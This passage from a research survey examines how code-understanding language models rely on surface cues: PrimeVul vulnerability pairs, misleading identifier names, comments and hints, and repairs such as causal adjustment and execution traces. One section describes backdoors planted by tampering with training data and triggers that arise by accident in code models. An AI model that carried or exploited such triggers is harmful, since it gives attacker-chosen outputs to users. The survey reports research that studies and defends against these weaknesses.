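PrimeVul, a dataset from 2024, addresses some of these problems with stricter labelling. According to *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's main rule is to use only fixes that changed a single function. This excludes harmless functions that a fix changes incidentally. Such functions caused 38–66% of the wrong labels in the three datasets that Risse, Liu and Böhme examined. PrimeVul also uses official vulnerability reports that name the flawed function or file.

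PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions. *Reva* (2026), which tests a newer detector on PrimeVul, reports 3,789 pairs for training, 480 for validation and 435 for testing. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. It gets none if it flags both, clears both, or flags only the patched one.

Under this rule, fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters got only 1.6–3.0% of the pairs right in PrimeVul's original tests, mostly because they labelled both versions safe. GPT-4 got 12.9% with step-by-step reasoning. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (January 2026) found the opposite error in language models fine-tuned without written reasoning, which tended to flag patched functions as vulnerable because they resembled the unpatched versions.

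### Current language models on pairs

Most of the detectors described so far are small networks that researchers trained for this one task. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave pairs to general-purpose language models instead. They used five published benchmarks, including PrimeVul, and a collection of their own. Each model saw one function at a time and answered three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are results for 1,000 pairs from their own collection:

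| Model | Pair right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 67% | 10% | 5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 52% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score but got only 11% of the pairs right. It scored well on F1 because it flagged most functions, and flagging every function in a balanced set gives an F1 score of 67%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes its researchers' own model, also found that models flag too many functions in C code. Four of the six leading models it tested flagged at least 95% of the vulnerable functions, but no more than 58% of the functions each one flagged were vulnerable.

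The share of correct pairs can also be misleading. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right on average, as many as Grok 4.3, but it would also get 25% backwards. In general, a model that flags every function with the same probability p, regardless of its code, will on average get p × (1 − p) of the pairs right and the same share backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of backwards pairs from the share of correct ones. The difference is 22 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 for GPT-5.2.

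For 37 of the 68 models tested, most of them small open models, the difference could have been zero. Nearly all the models gave the two versions the same verdict more often than chance would predict. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the code shared by both versions determines the verdicts.

This conclusion is too sweeping for the strongest models, which seldom gave the vulnerable and patched versions different verdicts but were usually right when they did. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the vulnerable version and passed the patched one 90% of the time. The figure was 87% for Grok 4.3 and 85% for GPT-5.2, but only 65% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

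A low score on pairs can also have causes other than a shortcut. The function alone may not contain enough information, and a patched function may have a second flaw that the model is right to report. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs. Memorised labels don't seem to have helped the models much, since most of the benchmarks were public before the models' release and the scores were still low. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens increased its share of correct pairs by only two percentage points, which could be chance.

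Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe on the open models' internal activations to look for information the models weren't using. Given two versions of the code of nearly equal length, the probe identified the vulnerable one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a method based on word frequencies. But its accuracy was only 55% when the patch had removed code instead of adding it. The probe had apparently learned to recognise added code, which is a surface pattern. The models therefore represent something about the patch that their verdicts don't reflect, but the result doesn't show that they recognise the flaw.

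### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

Lu and colleagues removed one of these objections by including the surrounding code. They gave ten language models 114 real vulnerabilities and their patches, along with the relevant callers, type definitions and global variables. The models also had to name the cause of the flaw. GPT-5 compared the models' explanations with reference explanations checked by human experts, and its judgements matched the experts' about 95% of the time.

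Wrong explanations accompanied 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, a call to `strncpy` could read past the end of its source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed this advice would leave the flaw in place. Even the best models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, handled both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of the pairs. Missing context therefore can't explain all the failures on pairs.

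Lu and colleagues also tested whether correct explanations survive changes to the surface. They took 100 small programs from Juliet, a public test suite, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes, leaving the flawed lines as they were. These are F1 scores that count a reported flaw as a hit only if the explanation is right:

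| Model | Original | Altered | Original, flaw type given | Altered, flaw type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 87% | 71% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | 93% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 96% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 24% | 51% | 58% |

Averaged over all ten models, the score fell by 26.7 points without a hint and by 14.5 points when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 23% on the altered programs without the hint, but 80% with it. It could evidently still follow the altered code, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower score. The changes may have removed cues that had directed the model to the right kind of flaw, or the added code may have distracted it. Juliet has also been public for years, so the models may have recognised some of the original programs.

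Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. The models they tested could not search the rest of the project or run the program, whereas the AI agents that now find vulnerabilities in real software can do both.

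## Renamed identifiers: how far language models follow misleading names

Many of the edits in the vulnerability tests changed several things at once. Inserted code, for example, also makes a function longer. Renaming is a cleaner test, as long as the new name replaces the old one everywhere and isn't already in use. The operations, the numbers, the text strings and the order of execution all stay the same. This Python function counts the vowels in a lower-case text:

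```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

Here it is with neutral names:

```python
def func0(para0):
    var0 = 0
    for var1 in para0:
        if var1 in "aeiou":
            var0 += 1
    return var0
```

And here it is with names that suggest a search for the longest word in a sentence:

```python
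def longest_word(sentence):
    length = 0
    for word in sentence:
        if word in "aeiou":
            length += 1
    return length
```

All three versions return 3 for "banana". The second removes a clue to the function's purpose, while the third adds a false one. Both keep the string `"aeiou"` and the counter, so a careful reader can still work out what the function does.

### Four sets of names

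Research on renaming began with small networks such as code2vec, whose predicted method name could change completely when someone renamed a single variable. Shen and colleagues tested larger language models with a framework called Face/Off. They gave each program four sets of names: the original names, similar names, neutral placeholders such as `var0`, and misleading names from an unrelated program. They did not rename functions defined elsewhere, because that could break the program.

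The models had four tasks. They had to decide whether a description matched a piece of code, find the code that matched a description, summarise code in a sentence, and complete a partly written function. These are some of the results:

| Task and model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini (accuracy) | 88.26% | 84.65% | 79.73% | 67.89% |
| Matching, Llama 3 70B (accuracy) | 93.96% | 91.77% | 87.56% | 70.61% |
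| Search, Text-embedding-3 (mean reciprocal rank) | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o-mini (overlap with a human summary) | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini (share passing tests) | 88.19% | 76.38% | 83.85% | 73.22% |
| Completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (share passing tests) | 86.22% | 83.07% | 89.37% | 57.48% |

The search score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right result, multiplied by 100. A system that always ranked the right code second would score 50, slightly more than Text-embedding-3 scored with misleading names. *CLARC* (2026) confirms the problem for newer search models, including Voyage-code-3, all of which did much worse when the names were neutral or random.

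Half of the descriptions in the matching task were wrong, and GPT-4o-mini rejected nearly all of these whatever names the code used. It accepted 77% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names, 59% with neutral names and 39% with misleading names.

The completion scores are harder to interpret because models didn't receive a description of the task, so the function's name was often the clearest sign of what it should do. In one example, Shen and colleagues gave the name `even_odd_count` to a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, and GPT-3.5-turbo completed it by counting even and odd numbers. This failed the hidden tests, but a programmer might well have done the same.

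Models that summarise code depend heavily on names and seem to make little use of the order of the code. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.75 on the original programs and 14.97 on programs with neutral names. It still scored 15.04 on programs that kept the original names but had all their tokens randomly shuffled. However, the score rises with shared words, so a vague summary that mentions the right topic can score fairly well.

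### The true description or the borrowed one

These drops could mean only that the models had lost useful information. To test whether the models were also following the misleading names, Shen and colleagues gave each model the code and had it choose between two descriptions. One was correct, and the other described the program that had supplied the misleading names. Guessing would be right half the time.

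| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |

Neutral names made almost no difference to the first three models, so they didn't need the names to choose correctly. The misleading version differs only in its names, so the 20 to 25 points these models lost on it must come from following the borrowed names, not from lacking the original ones. They still chose correctly about three times out of four, so the code usually outweighed the names. GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than guessing.

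The summaries shifted in the same direction. With misleading names, they resembled the borrowed program's description more than a random description, but they resembled the correct description most. Function names seem to have the most influence. Renaming only the function lowered summary scores more than renaming a parameter or a local variable, even though a function's name usually appears just once in the code.

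### When nearby code settles the answer

Shen and colleagues also looked for a task in which names shouldn't matter. They selected 317 variables whose type, such as whole number or list, was clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models to identify each one's type. In each case, they then renamed only the variable in question.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
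|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the differences from the results with the original names was statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names than with the original ones. Models can evidently disregard a wrong name when the answer is easy to find in the code. But this edit was also much milder, because it changed one name per program instead of nearly all of them, and most of the variables had simple types.

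### Warnings and retraining

A warning might help if the models assumed that names were reliable. Shen and colleagues showed them examples of renamed code with correct answers, or told them to replace all names with neutral ones before answering. These prompts improved several of the summaries of misleadingly named code, but none raised the scores to their original level.

The researchers also retrained three smaller models on code with neutral names. These are the summary scores for one of them, CodeT5:

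| Names in the training data | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| Half original, half neutral | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

Training on the mixed data improved CodeT5's performance on code with missing names without lowering its original score, but it hardly helped with misleading names. The loss argument would predict this, because every descriptive name in the mixed data was accurate, so training did not penalise the model for relying on such names. Shen and colleagues didn't train on misleading names, so their results can't show whether that would have worked better.

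### Purpose and behaviour in newer models

All the language models in the Face/Off tests date from 2024 or earlier. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models and separated questions about what a program is for from questions about what it returns.

For the first question, they asked models to summarise Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) and solutions to programming contests. GPT-4o then graded the summaries out of 100.

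| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Contest solutions, original | Contest solutions, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper, which GPT-4o recognised when the code had its original names. After renaming, it described line by line how the code updates a grid, without saying what the grid was for. This summary is accurate but poor, and part of the loss is reasonable because a class's name may be the best evidence of its purpose. Renaming had little effect on results for contest solutions, whose variables typically already have names of only one or two letters.

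What a program returns, by contrast, doesn't depend on its names at all. Le and colleagues asked the same models to work through programs step by step and predict the output. Besides neutral and misleading names, they used lookalike names, made of characters that are hard to tell apart. These are the shares of correct predictions for 96 of the more complex contest solutions:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Lookalike | Misleading |
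|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |

Misleading names lowered scores the most in Shen and colleagues' tests, but here they lowered them by at most about 5 points. Lookalike names had the largest effect on every model, which suggests that the models were mixing up variables more than they were being misled by false names. People would also find lookalike names hard to tell apart.

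Some of the loss may come from memorisation. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the published benchmark. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o gave the old published output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and twice with misleading ones. The original names apparently helped it recall a stored answer. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these programs but still lost 7.5 points with lookalike names, so memorisation can't explain all of the loss.

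### Reasoning models

The clearest evidence that the effect shrinks comes from models that reason at length before they answer. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) also asked models to predict outputs. Among 17 ordinary language models that answered directly, neutral names lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 points on contest solutions, but by only 2.4 points on a second set of programs, whose main function was already called `f`.

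They then combined neutral names with rewritten conditions and useless extra code. In separate tests, they left the code alone and added either comments that contradicted it or a plausible but false hint about the result. Comments never run, so they are surface patterns too. The table shows the change in accuracy on contest solutions, in percentage points:

| Model | Original accuracy | Names and structure | Misleading comments | False hints |
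|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | 67.8% | −24.2 | −28.0 | −20.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |

The first two rows make the best comparison because the models share the same base. The model without reasoning loses 24 points when names and structure change, while the model with reasoning loses almost none. A model that follows the program step by step can work out the answer without guessing from the names.

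Reasoning was less reliable against false hints. The version of o3-mini that reasoned longer lost more accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 resisted the hints but wrote almost three times as much as usual before answering. In 4 of 479 tasks, QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000 tokens. In these cases, its output first reached the correct answer, then mentioned the hint and expressed doubt about that answer. However, a hint is a stronger cue than a name because it contains a claim about the answer.

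Telling a model to ignore comments helped only when the model also worked step by step. Working this way, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92% on the original programs and 70% on programs with misleading comments, and the instruction raised the 70% to 82%. The same instruction made no real difference when GPT-4o answered directly.

In a revised version of *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested newer models on programs whose variables had been given random names such as `eAJMfVcq`. On contest solutions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, while Gemini-3's fell from 100% to 68.1%. On a second benchmark, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by one percentage point and Gemini-3's fell by 10.5.

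Small gains like GPT-5.2's probably mean little, since each program could have two renamed variants, which gave the model two chances to be right. Gemini-3's loss is hard to explain. Experts judged the reasoning sound in 99.8% of its answers to the original programs, so it wasn't guessing from the names. The loss could reflect a technical problem or a real weakness.

The paper's most dramatic result is that both models scored about 70 points lower after an edit that moves the last steps of a loop outside it. GPT-5.2 scored 29.0% and Gemini-3 29.6%, and their scores were also close on the second benchmark. This similarity suggests that only a minority of the programs had a loop that the researchers could edit in this way, and that the others counted as failures, so I would not read much into the drop.

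*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on programs with CodeCrash's edits and found that accuracy fell by an average of 14.1%. But 15 of the 26 models got less than 64% of the unedited programs right, compared with 97.8% for GPT-5, so the average may be a poor guide to how the edits affect the strongest models.

A model may output a wrong name even when it has understood the code. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 two JavaScript programs with misleading names. The model corrected the names when the code was readable. When it had to restore an obfuscated version, it kept them, often next to comments that correctly described what the code did. Asking it to write a fresh implementation removed most of the wrong names, but asking it to check them didn't help. This is a small case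 study, but it suggests that the model sometimes treats names as text to preserve.

### Familiar names with new meanings

Renaming tests invariance, while the matching sensitivity test keeps the familiar names and changes what they mean. In Python, for example, one line at the top of a program can swap `len`, which normally measures length, with `print`. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) gave language models programs that began with such a swap. The models tended to continue as if the names still had their usual meanings, and some larger models preferred the wrong continuation more strongly than smaller ones did.

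*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) extends the idea from function names to the symbols of a programming language. Models received written rules for a language and had to apply them to programs. Several leading and open models benefited from the rules when symbols had their standard meanings, but their performance fell sharply when the rules changed those meanings.

Such a fall could occur because a model keeps applying the old rules or because new rules are hard to learn. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) includes two conditions that can help to separate these causes. In one, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In the other, unfamiliar symbols have the standard meanings. Both require a model to follow new rules, but only the first condition's rules conflict with what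 it learned in training. This comparison is similar to the one between misleading and neutral names.

### Accidental triggers

A single ordinary name can sometimes change a model's answer on many different programs. Attackers can create this effect deliberately with a backdoor, by tampering with training data so that a particular piece of text, the trigger, produces an output they have chosen. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found that models trained normally on clean data can have triggers too. These accidental triggers were common in the six older models they examined, including CodeBERT, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, on tasks such as finding defects and summarising code.

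One cause of these unplanted triggers was bias in the training data, such as a name that occurs mostly in flawed functions. Triggers carried over between models fine-tuned on the same data, which fits this explanation. They were weaker than planted triggers. The researchers found them through a deliberate search, so the results don't show how often everyday code activates one.

### Programmers rely on names too

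People also use names to understand code, which is an obvious objection to all these tests. Shen and colleagues accept this, and cite research showing that descriptive names help programmers find defects faster and that misleading cues can give them a false first impression. It is not yet known whether false names mislead people as easily as they mislead models.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* compares people and models on the same renamed code. The human results come from an earlier study, in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions.

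| Reader | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Overall, the students' accuracy hardly changed without descriptive names, but they took noticeably longer. The two models' accuracy barely changed with neutral names but fell 11 to 12 percentage points with misleading ones, much like that of the models that had to choose between two descriptions. For the larger model, most of the loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a drop from 70% to 65% in Python.

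The most experienced students did best with misleading names. The researchers infer that experts rely on structure instead of names, but that wouldn't explain why misleading names would help. Chance is a more likely explanation because the group was so small.

Both models in the table are small reasoning models, far weaker than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1. They and two other small reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, whereas ordinary models of similar size did not. So some of their errors probably come from code that is hard for anyone to follow. The students only predicted outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether programmers would beat GPT-4o-mini's 76% at choosing between a true description and one that fits the misleading names.

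## Attempted repairs and what they reveal about the cause

Trying to repair a model also tests the explanation for why it fails. If a vulnerability detector fails on new projects because it relies on variable names, training it not to rely on them should make it more accurate on those projects. If the training only makes the detector resistant to renaming, the reliance on names was a weakness but not the main cause of the failures.

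XDA and the detectors that Risse and Böhme retrained learned to handle particular edits but not new ones, and warnings in the prompt only partly offset misleading names. A repair is therefore convincing only if it also works on changes absent from the training data.

*SemRep* (2026), which trains a model on semantics-preserving transformations, takes its test changes to comments, syntax and layout from earlier work. This is only a partial safeguard, because borrowed edits can still resemble the ones used in training.

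### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual example is a program changed by the smallest edit that reverses its correct label. If a detector trains on both the original and the edited program, the names and layout they share appear equally often with each label, so those features do not predict the label.

In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta tried this on the 14,944 PrimeVul functions associated with missing checks on input, of which only 471 were vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each function, adding a flaw to safe code or removing one from vulnerable code. In one example, a safe function passes a fixed value to a command, and the rewritten version instead passes a new parameter, `user_input`, without checking it. After the researchers discarded failed rewrites, 13,778 pairs remained.

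They trained the same graph network on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions, then tested each version on the same held-out pairs:

| Training data | Pair right | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 4.5% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| 90% originals | 74.1% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Half originals | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten functions only | 41.5% | 57.4% | 0.7% |

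The large gain may have come from the network learning to recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits rather than the absence of checks. Since most of the original functions were safe, GPT-4o-mini wrote 96.9% of the vulnerable examples and 3.1% of the safe ones. A detector that flagged everything GPT-4o-mini had rewritten would get about 96.9% of the pairs right, slightly more than the best network did. The researchers weakened this cue by repeating the rarer kinds of example during training to balance the classes. But the training data had only about 340 distinct safe rewrites, few enough for a network to memorise.

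When Risse and Böhme trained detectors on pairs made from real patches, accuracy on new pairs reached only 59.8%. The gap between this and results on machine-written flaws suggests that machine-written flaws are easier to spot than real ones, although the detectors and flaws were different.

One example does favour the repair. It is a function that uses an unchecked value, `mode`, to look up a table entry. Based on attribution scores, the network trained only on originals relied mostly on `EPERM`, a standard error code, while the half-and-half network relied more on the table lookup, where the flaw is. Egea and colleagues also measured the lowest accuracy in any group of similar functions, which was 80–90% for the half-and-half network. But they formed the groups by clustering the network's own representations, so the rewritten safe functions may not have had a group of their own. Accuracy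 on those functions alone, or on pairs written by people, would be more informative.

### Causal adjustment

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, first looked for the cues that three transformer detectors were using. They listed the variable names that occurred in vulnerable training functions but never in safe ones, and the reverse. They then renamed the variables in each test function with common names from the opposite list. In a second test, they inserted calls typical of the opposite class into code that never runs. These are F1 scores for two of the detectors:

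| Edit to the test functions | CodeBERT, Devign | UniXcoder, Devign | CodeBERT, BigVul | UniXcoder, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 63% | 36% | 38% |
| Random names | 61% | 63% | 32% | 36% |
| Names from the opposite class | 52% | 52% | 21% | 18% |
| Random unused code | 61% | 62% | 35% | 36% |
| Unused calls from the opposite class | 52% | 34% | 10% | 11% |

Random names and random unused code made little difference, so most of the damage came from what the chosen names and calls suggested. This is good evidence that the detectors used both names and calls as cues. The edits were deliberately extreme, though, so they don't show how often ordinary code misleads a detector.

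The repair, CausalVul, treats these cues as a problem of confounding, where a hidden factor influences two things and makes them appear connected. Suppose that junior programmers make more mistakes and also like to call variables `myvar`. The name then predicts flaws, although renaming the variable would not remove any. Statisticians distinguish P(y | x), the probability of label y among functions like x in the data, from P(y | do(x)), the probability if someone set the code to x regardless of who would normally write it. If m stands for the misleading cues, a rule called backdoor adjustment gives:

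P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(y | x, m) × P(m)

The formula estimates the verdict on x in combination with every possible set of cues, then averages the verdicts according to how common each set is. CausalVul approximates this in three steps:

1. An existing detector turns the function into a list of numbers, r, which may reflect both the flaw and the names.
2. During training, the method picks a second function that has the same label and shares many of the telltale names or calls. The detector's early layers, which tend to represent simple features, turn it into another list, m. A small classifier learns to predict the label from r and m together, and should come to use m for what the names reveal.
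3. To judge a new function, the method combines its r with the m of 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the 40 predictions. The influence of the names in m should then largely cancel out.

The classifier may still use the names, because they remain in r and nothing forces it to ignore them there. The formula is exact only if m includes every feature through which the author or project affects both the code and the label. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume r contains the real causes of the flaw.

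The table compares F1 scores before and after the repair. The second row uses a variant designed for names, the third uses one designed for calls, and the other rows use one designed for both.

| Test | CodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Devign, unedited | 61% → 65% | 64% → 66% |
| Devign, misleading names | 52% → 58% | 52% → 54% |
| Devign, misleading calls | 52% → 62% | 35% → 57% |
| Trained on Devign, tested on BigVul | 11% → 12% | 10% → 12% |
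| Trained on BigVul, tested on Devign | 8% → 17% | 7% → 18% |

The method was designed to remove the cues in the misleading names and calls, so the last two rows are the more independent test. The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 200% on new data, which refers to another variant's rise from 7% to 21%. Flagging every function in Devign would score about 65%. Names and calls therefore seem to explain only a small part of the failure on new data. Some of it may not involve shortcuts. Only about 6% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, compared with roughly half of Devign's, so a detector trained on BigVul will probably flag too few functions in Devign.

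*A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025) changes the training instead of averaging predictions afterwards. Its method, CausalCode, creates edited examples that break the link between a cue and the label, and adds a loss term that favours representations unaffected by such edits. On four tasks, including code translation and repair, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT resisted attacks better with CausalCode than with earlier methods. The range of tasks is encouraging, but a model that resists attacks may still handle new projects poorly, as the work of Li and colleagues on a project-bias regulariser showed.

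### Learning from execution

If models learn surface patterns because their training data never shows what programs do, adding records of execution should help. Pei, Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Trex*, give an example of what such records could teach. Each row shows a pair of instructions:

| First instruction | Second instruction | Value in `ecx` |
|---|---|---|
| `mov eax, 2` | `lea ecx, [eax+4]` | 6 |
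| `mov eax, 2` | `lea ecx, [eax+eax*2]` | 6 |

The two pairs match because both calculations give 6. A model could instead match them because they share most of their text, but then it would also match them if the 4 became a 5.

To collect such values, an emulator runs each function from random starting values and records what every instruction does. These records, called micro-traces, may include states that could never occur in the full program, but they still show correctly what individual instructions do. Trex first learns to fill in hidden instructions and values. It then learns from labelled pairs to recognise functions compiled from the same source. This second stage uses only the instructions, so an analyst doesn't have to run anything.

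Pei and colleagues tested Trex on about 1.5 million functions from 13 projects, compiled for four processor families with four optimisation levels and five kinds of obfuscation. With all of these varying at once, the AUC averaged 0.958. They kept the test functions out of training and excluded each tested project from the first stage of training. But the training pairs included the same kinds of optimisation and obfuscation as the test pairs, so the result shows that Trex handles new functions but does not show that it handles new transformations. The later study in which BinShot failed on reordered blocks and Trex did not is better evidence on new transformations.

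*NeuDep* (Pei, Geng and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to the harder question of whether two instructions can access the same place in memory. It describes a function in the web server nginx that reads from `[rax+8]` and later writes to `[rbp+rbx]`. The two expressions refer to the same address, but an earlier network trained only on code placed them in different regions of memory. The researchers suspect that the register `rbp` misled the network, because `rbp` usually points to the stack but here held the number 8.

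NeuDep's test is stricter than Trex's. The researchers left one optimisation level, obfuscation or project out of training at a time and compared the result with a model that had trained on other examples of it. Added up by type of change, the results are:

| Left out of training | True dependencies | Found, seen → unseen | False reports, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two projects | 548 | 404 → 399 | 148 → 188 |
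| Each of four optimisation levels | 4,558 | 3,826 → 3,787 | 604 → 844 |
| False branches | 3,144 | 3,131 → 2,946 | 104 → 925 |
| Each of three other obfuscations | 3,913 | 3,824 → 3,738 | 235 → 225 |

The paper summarises this as a 2.6% drop in detection and a 9% increase in false positives. Both figures are percentages of the true dependencies, but the number of false reports doubled. Precision fell from about 91% to 83%. Three-quarters of the extra false reports came from false branches, while the other obfuscations had almost no effect. Some of the reports counted as false may be correct, because the reference list contains only dependencies that occurred when the researchers ran the programs.

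This loss is much smaller than that of function detectors on unfamiliar compilers. But leaving out O2 still leaves O3 in the training data, which has much in common with O2. The researchers also didn't use the unseen conditions to test a version that had no pre-training, so the table can't show that learning from execution caused the robustness.

Meta's Code World Model (2025) brings the approach to large language models. Its training data includes records of how variables change as Python programs run line by line, much like the written-out states that corrected the parity failure in small transformers. To show that such records reduce shortcuts, a developer would have to train two models on the same code, one with the records and one without, and compare them on programs whose surface form has changed.

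### Architectures that ignore statement order

The order of the statements `x=2` and `y=4` makes no difference. A model could learn this from examples, but Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, designed a transformer whose output cannot change when such statements are reordered. Formally, m(g(c)) = m(c) for the model m, a program c and every permitted reordering g.

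A transformer normally receives each token's position in the text. The SymC design instead uses a graph of which statements depend on which others. It weights one statement's influence on another by their contents and their distance in this graph. Swapping `x=2` and `y=4` doesn't change those distances, so each statement keeps the same representation when it moves. Averaging the representations then gives the same result in any order.

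The researchers compared how well SymC and other models predicted function names. The other models included DOBF, which had been trained to restore the original names in obfuscated code.

| Model | F1 score, original order | F1 score, reordered | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9% | 34.6% | 14% |
| Code Llama | 31.7% | 31.4% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3% | 30.7% | 43% |
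| DOBF | 16.3% | 20.1% | 41% |

SymC completely removes the instability caused by reordering statements, but that instability hardly affected the language models' scores. GPT-4 changed 43% of the names it predicted and scored slightly higher. Some of these changes may be unrelated to statement order, since a language model can name the same code differently on two attempts. Reordering did more harm in machine code. When predicting the types of a function's arguments, PalmTree, a model pre-trained on machine instructions, fell from an F1 score of 0.59 to 0.41, while SymC stayed at 0.88.

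SymC also did fairly well on source code edits outside its guarantee, such as renamed variables and rewritten loops. On these, it beat GPT-4 by 16.1% but lost to Code Llama by 10%. On machine code, it beat PalmTree by 33.8% for familiar compiler optimisations and obfuscations, and by a slightly smaller 30.7% for unfamiliar ones.

The guarantee covers only reversible rearrangements, so it excludes adding or deleting code, and nobody knows how to express everything GCC does at O3 as such rearrangements. The analysis that builds the graph conservatively treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so the guarantee also excludes many harmless reorderings.

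Another repair is to pre-train models on obfuscated code. Restoring missing names forces a model to use the rest of the code, and ObscuraCoder (2025) builds on this idea with paired ordinary and obfuscated programs. DOBF was pre-trained to restore names, but its answer still changed for 41% of the reordered functions, so this training did not stop it from depending on statement order. Training without meaningful names also doesn't necessarily protect a model from false names, which still misled CodeT5 after it was trained on neutral names.

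### What data, objective and architecture contribute

Most of these repairs change several things at once. Ablations, which remove one component and measure the loss, help to separate their effects.

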